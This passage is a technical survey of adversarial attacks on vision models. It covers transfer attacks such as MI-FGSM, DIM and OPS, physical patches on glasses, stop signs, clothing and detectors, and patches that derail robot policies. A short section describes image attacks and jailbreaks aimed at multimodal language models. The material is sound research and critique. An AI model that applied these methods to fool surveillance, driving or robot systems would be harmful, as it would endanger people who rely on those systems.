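xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

Dividing by the ℓ1 norm puts the gradients of all steps on the same scale, and μ sets how much of the old total is kept. The usual value of 1 keeps all of it. Suppose the scaled gradient at one pixel value is 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 over four steps, in arbitrary units. I-FGSM moves the value up, down, up and down, back to its starting point. The running totals are 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, so MI-FGSM moves it up four times. Momentum raised the success rate on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9% without requiring extra gradient computations.

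VMI-FGSM also looks around the current image. It defines a correction V, the difference between the average gradient over nearby images and the gradient at the image itself:

V(x) = E[∇L(x′)] − ∇L(x), for random x′ near x

The attack then replaces ∇L(xₜ) in the momentum rule with ∇L(xₜ) + V(xₜ). As Wang and colleagues state the method, the two gradients at xₜ cancel, so the attack follows the average gradient of the neighbourhood. A slope that exists only at a single point has little effect on that average. However, the attack must compute several gradients per step.

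Later attacks look for a flat maximum, where the loss stays high even if the image changes a little. Suppose one image has a surrogate loss of 5 that drops to 1 a short distance away, and another has a loss of 4 that drops only to 3.5. If the target's loss surface resembles the surrogate's but is slightly displaced, the second image is the safer choice. An attack called MEF searches for flat maxima directly by maximising the lowest loss in the image's neighbourhood, and it reuses gradients to save computation. Wang and colleagues found MEF the strongest of the attacks that change only how the gradient is computed and used, but this doesn't establish that flatness is the reason. In *Transferability Bound Theory*, Fan, Li and colleagues call the benefit of flatness a prevailing belief and examine whether theory supports it.

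Other researchers kept the gradient the same and changed the step computed from it. AI-FGTM replaces the sign function with tanh, according to *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023). Tanh moves pixel values with weak gradients less than those with strong gradients, whereas the sign function moves both by the same amount. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) achieves something similar by giving each pixel value its own scaling factor, which can decrease but never increase. If the accumulated gradient at a pixel value is 4 and later drops to 1, the attack takes a full step at first and then a quarter of a step.

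### Changing the image before computing the gradient

Training on shifted, cropped and recoloured photographs keeps a classifier from memorising its training images. Transfer attacks borrow the idea to stop a perturbation from depending on one surrogate. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives a common formula:

maximise E[L(f(T(x + δ)), y)] over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

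Here T is a random transformation and E is the average over many draws of it. The diverse inputs method (DIM) resizes the image to a random size and pads it back to a fixed one. The gradient passes back through the padding and resizing to the original pixels. Fine detail that works only at one exact scale and position helps little when the image is randomly resized and shifted, so the attack comes to rely on patterns that still work after these changes.

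The translation-invariant method (TIM) is designed to produce perturbations that still work when the image shifts by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for every shift would be slow, but if the network responds to a shifted image much as it does to the original, the gradient for the shifted image is roughly the original gradient, shifted. Averaging over many shifts then amounts to blurring a single gradient, so TIM replaces ∇L(xₜ) with W ∗ ∇L(xₜ), where W is a Gaussian blur. For example, if three neighbouring gradient values are 3, −1 and 2, a simple blur with weights (¼, ½, ¼) changes the middle value to 0.75 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75, and the attack raises a pixel that it would otherwise have lowered.

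TIM's average success rate was almost the same as that of plain MI-FGSM, but the two methods' results differed on individual targets. Against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, TIM raised the success rate from 13.3% to 32.3%. Against Swin, a vision transformer, it lowered the rate from 28.1% to 19.0%. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another, whereas a convolutional network passes small filters over it. Perhaps TIM's smoother perturbation survives cleaning better but works less well against the transformer. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, found that perturbations often lose their effect when shifted relative to the image, so the weakness TIM tries to address is real.

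*The Ultimate Combo* (2023) tests 46 image transformations. By its count, earlier transfer attacks had used only six. Simple colour changes did about as well as the best existing methods, and combining more transformations mostly continued to help. These results make it harder to argue that any single transformation works because it reflects something special about how networks process images.

Operator-Perturbation-based Stochastic optimization (OPS), from Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, applies many of these ideas together. A classifier that first transforms its input is, in effect, a slightly different classifier, so random transformations turn one surrogate into many. Each iteration works as follows:

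1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Make five copies and add random noise to each. The noise limit varies from half the budget to three times the budget.
3. Apply five random operations to each copy. Each one combines up to four transformations, including scaling and DIM's resizing and padding.
4. Compute a gradient through all 25 results, average them with the first one, and take a momentum step.

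At these default settings, ten iterations need 10 × (5 × 5 + 1) = 260 backward passes, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM. More samples make the attack stronger. When attacks computed on the small ResNet-18 were used on the vision transformer ViT, the success rate rose from 58.7% with 260 passes to 71.2% with 1,010 and 76.3% with 9,010.

### Attacking features and rewriting the backward pass

The final scores of two classifiers can depend on their features in different ways even when the features themselves are similar. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) therefore works on a layer in the middle of the surrogate. It hides random parts of the image in several copies and computes, for each copy, how strongly every feature in that layer affects the output. The average over the copies gives each feature k a weight Δₖ. The attack then solves

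minimise Σₖ Δₖ · Fₖ(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where Fₖ is the strength of feature k. If one feature has a weight of 0.8 and another −0.5, the attack suppresses the first and strengthens the second. The random masks average out effects that depend on a few particular pixels. In Wang and colleagues' tests FIA did little better than MI-FGSM, but a successor called BFA, which tries to separate features peculiar to the surrogate from those that other models share, reached an average of about 71%.

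The attacker can also leave the loss as it is and change how the surrogate computes its gradient. In a residual network such as ResNet-50, each block adds the output of its layers, r(z), to its input z, giving z′ = z + r(z). The gradient through a block is 1 + r′, where the 1 comes from the direct connection and r′ from the block's layers. The skip gradient method (SGM) multiplies r′ by a number γ below 1 during the backward pass only. The surrogate's predictions stay the same, but its gradient depends less on the layers inside the blocks.

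As a simplified example, suppose r′ is 0.8 in each of three successive blocks. The full gradient is then 1.8³ = 5.83, and the path that uses only direct connections contributes 1, or 17%. Setting γ to 0.5 reduces the full gradient to 1.4³ = 2.74 and raises the direct path's share to 36%.

Linear backpropagation (LinBP) ignores the ReLU in the backward pass, so gradients also pass through units that the ReLU had set to zero. It achieved an average success rate of almost 47%. Backward propagation attack (BPA) replaces the ReLU's abrupt derivative with a smooth one, does the same for pooling layers, and reached 66.5%.

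Retraining the surrogate produced an even larger gain. The distribution relevant attack (DRA) fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class, and achieved 86.4%. DRA transferred better than OPS to two of the five defences in the benchmark, including the adversarially trained model, which it fooled on 70.8% of images. The attacker fine-tunes the surrogate once and can then use it for any number of images.

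### Combining several surrogates

A perturbation that fools four different networks can't depend entirely on the peculiarities of one. Liu and colleagues attacked several surrogate models at once by averaging their output probabilities. Dong and colleagues later tried averaging the logits or the losses instead.

Whether an attack averages the surrogates' losses or their logits affects how much each surrogate influences it. Suppose two surrogates classify images as "cat" or "dog". The first still gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, while the attack has already reduced the second's to 0.01. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit gap is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. This factor is 0.01 for the first surrogate and 0.99 for the second, so averaging losses gives the surrogate already fooled 99 times as much weight as the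 one not yet fooled, while averaging logits gives both gaps equal weight.

Wang and colleagues attacked four convolutional networks together. The basic ensemble's success rates averaged 52.2% on the nine models and defences outside this group, compared with 27.7% for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone. Their results hardly support their conclusion that methods with adaptive weights or gradient corrections beat simple averaging. Of the four methods they cite for it, AdaEA scored 67.1% over all 13 models, against 66.8% for the basic ensemble, and the other three scored lower. MBA, which samples many variants of a surrogate after a single round of fine-tuning, did better, with 74.1%.

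### What the 2026 benchmark compares

The benchmark uses 1,000 ImageNet-style images and tests each attack on 13 models: four convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. The attacks in the table use ResNet-50 as their only surrogate.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained model | Average, 13 models | Average without ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% | 30.3% | 28.7% |
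| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| AI-FGTM | 52.9% | 13.2% | 40.5% | 36.3% | 31.0% |
| AdaMSI-FGM | 64.6% | 15.1% | 40.6% | 39.9% | 34.9% |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 68.4% | 47.6% | 77.5% | 75.7% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% | 91.2% | 90.4% |

The published averages include ResNet-50, the model the attacks were computed on, where they don't have to transfer. Including it raises the averages of weak iterative attacks most. Excluding it lowers I-FGSM's average by six points and OPS's by less than one.

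The figures for the adversarially trained model need a different correction, because the success rate counts every wrong answer. The model gave about 40% wrong answers under six attacks of very different strength, so most of these are probably images that it misclassifies without any attack. If so, only MEF and OPS raised its error rate much.

Wang and colleagues point out that some later attacks, such as AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, score below VMI-FGSM, and they take this as a sign of unfair comparisons in the original papers. They are right that this is common, since ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after VMI-FGSM in their table have a lower average. But the benchmark fixes the number of iterations, not the number of gradients computed. VMI-FGSM averages gradients over a whole neighbourhood, while AI-FGTM computes one gradient per iteration and AdaMSI-FGM changes only the momentum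 and the step size. MI-FGSM is therefore the fairer comparison for both. AI-FGTM still scores two points below MI-FGSM, but AdaMSI-FGM scores slightly above it.

The same problem affects the top of the ranking. At its default settings, OPS needs 26 times as many backward passes as MI-FGSM, and it combines momentum, neighbouring gradients and transformations, which the benchmark otherwise tests mostly one at a time. Wang and colleagues give each attack's settings only in their published code. Their result for OPS on ViT, 90.6%, is far above the 58.7% that Guo and colleagues obtained with 260 passes from a smaller surrogate. The result for L2T, which learns its transformations, rose much less, from 51.6% in Guo and colleagues' study to 63.2% in the benchmark. The benchmark may therefore have used one of the versions of OPS that need more computation, although the different surrogate could also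 explain some of the gap.

Guo and colleagues compared success with running time. OPS could reach a higher success rate than DIM or DEM, which averages several of DIM's transformed images, but with little computation both did better than OPS in a similar running time. Most of the operations OPS draws are weaker than DIM's resizing, and an attack with only a few samples may not draw resizing at all.

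The benchmark's ranking therefore shows which attack fools the most models when computation is unlimited. For an attacker who can compute only ten gradients per image, DIM (49.6%) and the modified backward pass of BPA (66.5%) look much better than their overall ranks suggest. Giving every method 260 iterations would not make the comparison fair, because extra steps can make I-FGSM overfit even more. A fair test would allow every method the same number of gradients, used in whatever way suits it. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use. They also ask them to save adversarial images as ordinary files before testing, since some studies have tested unrounded values that no image file could hold.

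Targeted attacks transfer much less reliably than untargeted ones. Even with 300 iterations, most of those in the benchmark had average success rates below 50%, and nearly all stayed between 0% and 0.3% against the adversarially trained model. This fits the suspicion that most of the untargeted "successes" against that model were images it would have misclassified anyway. OPS is the exception, with a targeted success rate of 45.2% on the adversarially trained model but only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16, which is hard to believe without a separate check. The best result in the comparison, 56.6%, came from L2T, a transformation borrowed from untargeted attacks, while the best method designed for targeted attacks reached 41.3%. Wang and colleagues nevertheless say that transformations designed for targeted attacks generally beat borrowed ones.

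### Attacks on multimodal language models

A multimodal language model accepts images along with text. Many such systems pass the picture through an image encoder, a network that turns it into a vector called an embedding. Contrastive training, a common way to build these encoders, places an image close to its own caption and far from others. This gives the attacker a natural surrogate. With an encoder E whose gradients are available and a picture t of something else, the attacker can solve

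maximise cos(E(x + δ), E(t)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way. If the target model's encoder also places the altered image near t, its language model receives input that represents t, while a person still sees x. Wang and colleagues attribute transfer between such models to the shared embedding space. They describe VLAttack, which alternates between changing the image and changing the accompanying text. They also describe other methods that use an attack on the text to guide the attack on the image.

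Attacks on ordinary classifiers have also worked well enough that researchers have tried them on commercial systems. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) introduces L2T and reports that it outperformed earlier methods in tests on Google Vision and on GPT-4V, an early multimodal model from OpenAI.

Success rates on these systems are not directly comparable with those on classifiers, because a language model answers in sentences and someone has to decide which sentences count as wrong. Suppose the picture shows a dog, the attacker's target is a ship, and the model describes "an animal near the water". The attack succeeds if the description only has to omit the word "dog", but fails if it has to mention a ship. A judge who compares meanings might accept the description as roughly correct, in which case the attack has neither caused an error nor produced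 the target.

An attack can also be a jailbreak, which tries to make the model comply with a request it should refuse rather than describe an image wrongly. A list of new papers hosted by Waseda University includes, for August 2026, *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*. The judge of a jailbreak has to assess whether the answer is harmful, even if the model has recognised everything in the picture correctly.

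## 2016–2026: how adversarial patches are constructed

Most attacks assume that the attacker can edit the image file. Someone who wants to fool a camera can usually change only an object in front of it, such as a road sign, a shirt or a pair of glasses. An adversarial patch suits this situation. The attacker chooses a region, described by a mask m that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and replaces everything in it with a patch p:

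x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p, with p ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. No budget ε limits the change inside the mask, so the patch can have any colours. But the patch will appear at different distances and angles and in different light, and the attacker doesn't know what the rest of the picture will contain.

The position of the mask can matter more than its size. The linear four-pixel classifier gives the image (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) a score of 2 and labels it "cat". A black patch on the first pixel lowers the score to −0.4, which changes the label to "dog". A patch on the other three pixels is three times as large but can lower the score only to 0, which doesn't cross the boundary.

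### Printed eyeglass frames

In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled face-recognition networks with printed eyeglass frames. Their paper, *Accessorize to a Crime*, explains why a faint perturbation would not survive printing. An attack on the whole face changed pixels by an average of only 1.7, while printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel.

The frames covered about 6.5% of the image. The attack gave them a solid colour, such as yellow, and then adjusted the colours by gradient descent for up to 300 steps. To prepare the pattern for a camera, Sharif and colleagues made three changes to the usual method:

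- The attack added up the loss over a set of photographs of the wearer, so that one pattern had to work for all of them. At each step it also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees.
- A smoothness term penalised large differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera is unlikely to capture accurately.
- A printability term penalised colours that the printer could not reproduce. To find out which colours it could, the team printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the result to 30 representative colours.

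In every attempt in digital tests on single photographs, the frames prevented three networks from recognising the wearer. Two of the networks, which could recognise 10 and 143 people, also misidentified the wearer as a randomly chosen target every time. For the third, which could recognise 2,622 celebrities, this success rate was 91.67%. Sharif and colleagues suspect that with so many classes, other people's faces sometimes lie between those of the wearer and the target. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), the same team presented frames that it describes as more robust and less conspicuous.

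### Expectation over transformation

Shifting the frames during the search makes the pattern tolerate small movements. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned this idea into a general method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Let t be a random transformation that stands for everything that happens to the picture before it reaches the classifier, such as rotation, dimming and camera noise. The attack solves

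maximise E[log P(c | t(x′))] over x′, subject to E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε

Here c is the target class and d measures visible difference. The constraint applies to the transformed pictures because the classifier receives those.

Nobody can compute the average over all possible views exactly, but the attack needs only its gradient. The choice of t does not depend on x′, so the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and a random sample of n transformations gives an estimate:

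∇E[log P(c | t(x′))] = E[∇log P(c | t(x′))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇log P(c | tᵢ(x′))

Each gradient has to pass back through its transformation. If t(x) = Ax + b, the chain rule multiplies the gradient at the transformed picture by the transpose of A. Suppose the attack draws three transformations: one leaves the picture unchanged, one halves its brightness and one shifts it. For one pixel value in the original, the corresponding gradients in the three resulting pictures are 0.6, 0.8 and −0.7. Halving the brightness also halves the effect of changing the original value, so the three contributions are 0.6, 0.4 and −0.7, which average 0.1. Another pixel value has less effect in the unchanged picture, but its contributions of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 average 0.27, so it has more effect across the three pictures.

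Athalye and colleagues also applied the method to solid objects. Here x is the texture, the flat colour pattern that covers the surface, and t renders the object in a random pose. For a fixed pose and lighting, each screen pixel is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the rendering has the form Mx + b. The renderer supplies a new M and b for each pose, and the attack computes the gradient through this formula instead of the renderer. Each step used 40 views, at least 8 of them new.

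In simulation, the flat images received the target label in 96.4% of random views, averaged over 1,000 photographs. For 200 textures on ten objects, the average was 83.4%, but some textures had much lower rates. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation. Transfer attacks such as DIM use a similar average, but they use transformations to approximate unknown networks rather than unknown viewing conditions.

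### One patch for any scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up trying to keep the change faint. They wanted a sticker that would make a classifier report a chosen class, such as "toaster", in any scene. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random training image x, a random position l and a random rotation and scale t.
2. Rotate and scale the patch, then paste it over the image at that position. Write the result as A(p, x, l, t).
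3. Run the classifier and compute the loss, −log P(c | A(p, x, l, t)).
4. Compute the gradient of the loss and pass it back through the network, the pasting and the transformation to the patch.
5. Change the patch to lower the loss. The training image and the network's weights stay the same.

Over many rounds, this minimises the average loss over images, positions and transformations. It is EOT with the background as another source of variation.

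A patch that must work anywhere in an image can be weaker at a particular place than one made for that place. In the four-pixel example, suppose a one-pixel patch lands on a random pixel. The average gradient of the score with respect to the patch is (4 − 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1, so the attack makes the patch black. This lowers the average score from 2 to 1.4, but it changes the label only when the patch lands on the first pixel. On the second pixel, it raises the score to 3.

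Brown and colleagues trained one patch on five ImageNet networks together, and another on four of them to test on the fifth. They tested each patch size on 400 images, placing the patch at random positions. According to *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), a patch in the white-box tests had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of conditions. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, that is a square of about 71 by 71 pixels. A disguised patch had to cover about 35% for a similar result. Brown and colleagues disguised one patch by keeping it close to a tie-dye peace sign. A photograph of a real toaster worked much less well than the computed patches.

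Karmon and colleagues tried much smaller patches, 42 by 42 pixels in a 299 by 299 image, or 2% of its area. They placed the patches near the corners to avoid covering the main object. Their attack raises the logit of the target class while lowering the logit of the current top class. When they computed a patch for one image and one position, Inception v3 classified the image as the target class in 91% of attempts. But moving the patch by one pixel restored the correct classification, and the pixel values in this test could fall outside the range a camera can record.

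They then drew a random image and position at every step, much as Brown and colleagues had done, and kept the pixel values valid. In the bottom right corner of 100 new images, these patches produced the target class 74.1% of the time. This rate isn't directly comparable with results for patches covering 10% of an image, because these 2% patches stayed upright, at one size and in one corner, and had to fool only the network used to compute them. Success also depended on the target class. "Baseball" was easy to produce, but "volcano" rarely worked, perhaps because a volcano's overall shape is harder to fit into a small square.

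It is unclear why patches work so well. Brown and colleagues argue that a classifier must label a picture by its most salient item, and that a patch can be more salient than any real object. Karmon and colleagues used gradients to look for the pixels that would have to change to restore the correct label. Many were outside the patch, and in some images the gradients within the patch were mostly small. This counts against the saliency explanation but doesn't refute it, because gradients measure only the effect of small changes, and a patch could determine the label even if small changes to it made little difference.

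### Road signs and the choice of position

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed stickers that made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. Their method, RP2, solves

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), c)] over δ

M is a mask that confines the change to part of the sign, NPS is the printability term of Sharif and colleagues, and xᵢ is a picture of the sign. Tᵢ rotates and resizes the stickers to match the sign in that picture. The pictures include computer-made variations and real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light. Eykholt and colleagues argue that using only artificial transformations, as Athalye and colleagues do, can miss subtle physical effects.

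The sticker attack on signs ran in two passes. In the first, it could change the whole sign under an ℓ1 penalty, and the largest changes showed where the classifier was most vulnerable. The researchers then drew a mask around those areas to set the position of the stickers, shaped it to look like graffiti or abstract art, and ran the attack again with an ℓ2 penalty.

Other methods position the patch using visual attention, a measure of which parts of the image affect the model most. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) reports that PS-GAN, which creates patches with a trained generator, does this.

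Choosing a patch's position before its texture can miss the best combination. In the four-pixel model, a black patch lowers the score if it covers the first pixel, but a patch on the second pixel must be white to do so. Gradient descent can adjust colours gradually, but the local gradient may not predict the effect of moving a patch to a distant part of the picture. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) describes an attack that uses reinforcement learning to select position and texture together. The program tries combinations, receives a reward when the model's answer gets worse, and learns to favour choices that bring higher rewards. *PatchCleanser* (2021) names PatchAttack as a reinforcement-learning method that works without the model's gradients. Sparse-RS can also search for patches. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists evolutionary searches and methods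 that estimate the gradient from scores among earlier approaches for object detectors.

### Hiding objects from a detector

An object detector has to find every object in a picture and draw a box around it, so an attacker must suppress many candidate boxes. YOLOv2, a popular detector of the time, divides the picture into a grid of 32 by 32 pixel cells and predicts five boxes per cell. A picture of 416 by 416 pixels therefore has 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidates. Each has an objectness score, which is the estimated probability that it contains any object, and a score for every class. If the patch suppresses one box around a person but leaves a neighbouring one, the detector still finds the person.

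This made early classifier attacks unreliable against detectors. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that the stop-sign stickers did not fool the leading detectors Lu and colleagues tested. Eykholt and colleagues later adapted RP2 to attack YOLO. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an extension of EOT for Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions and then classifies each one. The extension averages the loss over these regions as well as over the transformations.

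*DPatch* (2018) used a patch that does not need to touch the objects. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), the patch can go anywhere in the picture and makes the detector miss all the objects present. The patch reduced YOLO's mean average precision (mAP) from 65.70% to 0.02%. mAP combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its detections are right, averaged over classes.

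Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, wanted to hide only the person carrying the patch, a square of about 40 by 40 cm. People are harder to hide than stop signs because their clothes, poses and surroundings vary so much. The attack runs YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians, pastes the patch at a fixed position within each detected box, and runs the detector again. Before pasting, it rotates the patch by up to 20 degrees, changes its size, brightness and contrast, and adds noise. It then adjusts the patch to minimise

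L = αL_nps + βL_tv + L_obj

L_obj is the highest objectness score the detector still gives any box in the picture. If the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.7, the gradient at first comes only from the box with 0.9, then from the second box once the first scores lower than it. Neighbouring boxes are scored using much of the same picture area, so a change that lowers one score often lowers others too.

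L_tv is the smoothness term, also called total variation:

L_tv = Σ √((pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

For each pixel, it compares the value with the neighbours below and to the right. Take a grey 2 by 2 patch with 0.2 and 0.5 in the top row and 0.6 and 0.9 in the bottom row, and leave out neighbours that would lie outside the patch:

| Pixel | Difference below | Difference to the right | Contribution |
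|---|---|---|---|
| Top left, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5 |
| Top right, 0.5 | 0.4 | – | 0.4 |
| Bottom left, 0.6 | – | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bottom right, 0.9 | – | – | 0 |

The total is 1.2. A plain grey patch would score 0 and a black-and-white chequerboard 3.41, so the term pushes the attack towards larger areas of similar colour.

L_nps is the printability term. For each pixel, Thys and colleagues take the distance from its colour to the nearest printable colour. Sharif and colleagues had multiplied the distances to all 30 printable colours. That product is also 0 for a printable colour, but it can be nearly 0 for an unprintable one. If all 30 colours are 0.6 away, the nearest distance is 0.6, but the product is about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

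Thys and colleagues compared three versions of the detection loss. Recall is the share of people that the detector still found, counting its own detections without a patch as 100%:

| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Lowers the score for "person" | 77.58% |
| Lowers the product of both scores | 39.31% |
| Lowers objectness | 26.46% |

Lowering the score for "person" tended to make the detector assign another class instead. One patch that lowered both scores came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. The noise patch is an important control because covering part of a person is already enough to hide some people from the detector, and the random transformations may hide others. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* warns that heavy transformations in a test can make it hard to tell whether a patch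 works on the plain image.

The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. Thys and colleagues suggested training on several detectors at once. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xue, 2026) does this, adjusting weights during the search to balance the detectors. The best published results still come from attacking the detector used for training. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports a digital mAP of 6.95% for YOLOv9 on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs, with a patch trained on that detector.

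### Shirts, folds and repeating patterns

Thys and colleagues hoped to print their patch on a T-shirt, where a fold can hide one part of the print, compress another and leave the rest unchanged. Rotating or scaling a flat card, by contrast, affects the whole print. *Adversarial T-shirt!*, which *DePatch* (2024) cites as earlier work, addressed how to evade detectors with printed clothing.

EOT can handle cloth if the attack can sample realistic deformations. One standard tool is the thin-plate spline. The designer marks control points on the flat print, records where they appear on the worn shirt, and computes the smoothest warp that moves each point to its new place. If the left edge of the print moves 4 pixels to the right and the right edge stays where it is, a point halfway between them moves about 2 pixels. Each pixel of the warped print is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the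 flat one, so the warp again has the form Mx + b. The attack can average the gradient over many such warps and over changes in light and distance. The warp doesn't hide the cloth inside a fold, so a realistic simulation has to remove those parts separately.

A single print also disappears from view when its wearer turns around. *PBCAT* (2025) describes AdvTexture, which covers the whole garment with a repeating texture so that it works from many angles. Repetition helps because every window as large as one tile contains the whole pattern. If a strip reads ABCDABCD, a view of four neighbouring letters might show CDAB, but it always includes all four letters. The camera may see any such window, so the attacker has to train on windows that start at random points of the tile and continue across its edges.

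AdvTexture's patterns are conspicuous, so AdvCaT restricts the texture to shapes and colours typical of camouflage clothing. This leaves the attack less freedom but makes the result look like ordinary fabric. *AdvTiles* (2026) also produces camouflage, but builds it from several different tiles and optimises them together.

### From the screen to the street

Researchers test a patch digitally by pasting it into existing pictures, or physically by printing it and photographing the result. The table gives success rates for both kinds of test where the teams measured them. Success means that the model chose the target class, except in the first row and the clothing test.

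| Attack | Digital or simulated | Physical | Conditions of the physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglass frames, avoiding recognition (Sharif and colleagues) | 100% | 80–100% | Three people at a fixed distance, in a room without outside windows |
| Eyeglass frames, impersonation (Sharif and colleagues) | 92–100% | 16–100% | Same |
| Textured objects (Athalye and colleagues) | 83% on average | Turtle 82%, baseball 59% | 100 photographs of each 3D print, from many viewpoints |
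| Stop-sign stickers, two classifiers (Eykholt and colleagues) | – | 100% and 80% | 15 combinations of angle and distance, from 1.5 to 12 m |
| The same stickers filmed from a car (Eykholt and colleagues) | – | 84.8% and 87.5% of frames | Straight approach at up to 32 km/h, every tenth frame |
| Camouflage clothing (*AdvTiles*) | – | Above 90% at most angles | Full turn of the wearer |

Results for some people and targets differed greatly from the average. In two of the six impersonation tests, the eyeglass frames worked on only 16% of photographs. One man could not avoid recognition by the smaller network until the team enlarged his frames to 10% of the image. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him, because he was the only test subject who wore them in the training pictures.

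Eykholt and colleagues cropped each road-sign picture by hand so that the sign filled it. Their results depend on this step, which a car would not perform. With less regular crops, the attack produced the target class in an average of 70% of cases on one classifier and 60% on the other. The classifiers still misread the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, so when the attack missed its target class, the classifier more often chose another wrong class than the correct one.

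There is even less physical evidence for some well-known patches. When Brown and colleagues placed their printed toaster patch beside a banana, the network's classification changed from "banana", with 97% confidence, to "toaster", with 99%. The patch also fooled a phone app to some extent, but only when it filled much of the picture. Thys and colleagues filmed people carrying their printed patch and found that it generally worked if held in the right position, but they gave no success rate.

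Recent tests with moving cars are more realistic, but their conditions are still mild. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian wore an A4 sheet on the chest while a car approached at about 7 km/h. The detector found the pedestrian with more than 90% confidence when the sheet was blank and missed them when it carried the patch. The paper also compares rival patches by how long the person stays undetected, which matters more for a moving car than the share of individual frames in which the detector misses them.

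*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) makes a more controlled comparison by testing defences under common conditions, including on 540 frames of a printed patch taken with an iPhone. As the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres, the detector's average precision recovered from 60% to 85%. Doubling the distance quarters the number of pixels a patch covers, so fine details disappear first. Brighter light also weakened the attack. LGS and NAPGuard effectively eliminated the printed patch. The gap between digital and physical results affects defences as well as attacks. PAD had done well on digital patches, but it fell behind many other defences on the printed one because it often mistook people for patches and removed them.

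*ImageNet-Patch* supplies ready-made patches that researchers can apply to any model, so comparing classifiers digitally takes less computation. The patches were trained on several networks and under varied transformations. A model that resists these fixed patches may still fail against a new patch computed for it.

### Patches that disrupt robots

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and directly output a robot's movements. Patches against them have to keep working while the robot moves, because each wrong movement changes what the cameras see next.

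One such model, π0, produces a short sequence of movements from random noise. It starts with a noisy sequence A and improves it in ten steps, each of the form

A ← A + 0.1 · v(A, o)

where o is what the robot observes and v is a direction that the network predicts. An earlier benchmark had found π0 fairly robust. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, argue that previous attacks were weak because they ignored this process. Their attack looks for a patch that makes v at the first step as different as possible from its value without the patch:

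maximise E‖v(A, o with patch) − v(A, o)‖² over p

The patch was optimised with 500 steps of PGD on 696 images from the robot's wrist camera. It covered a 32-by-32-pixel area over the gripper, 2% of the image. Since the camera moves with the gripper, the patch stays in the same place in every frame.

In simulation, π0 completed 95.0% of tasks without a patch. DRIFT made it fail at 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise do, compared with 3.7% for a random patch and 13.2% for an earlier attack using a patch of the same size. Under DRIFT, the robot typically closed its gripper after about four control steps instead of 46, then moved around without approaching the object. A newer model, π0.5, was harder to attack, but a patch of 64 by 64 pixels raised its failure rate to 99.3%.

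Attacking more of the ten steps made the patch weaker. The failure rate fell to 77.5% with the first three steps in the objective and was 79.7% with the first five. Tae and Lee explain that the gradients of early and late steps point in partly opposite directions, so adding them cancels some of the signal. This may explain why attacking all ten steps is a bad idea, but it explains the drop at three steps less well, because the first step's gradient is closely aligned with those of its neighbours. The results for three and five steps also varied widely between runs.

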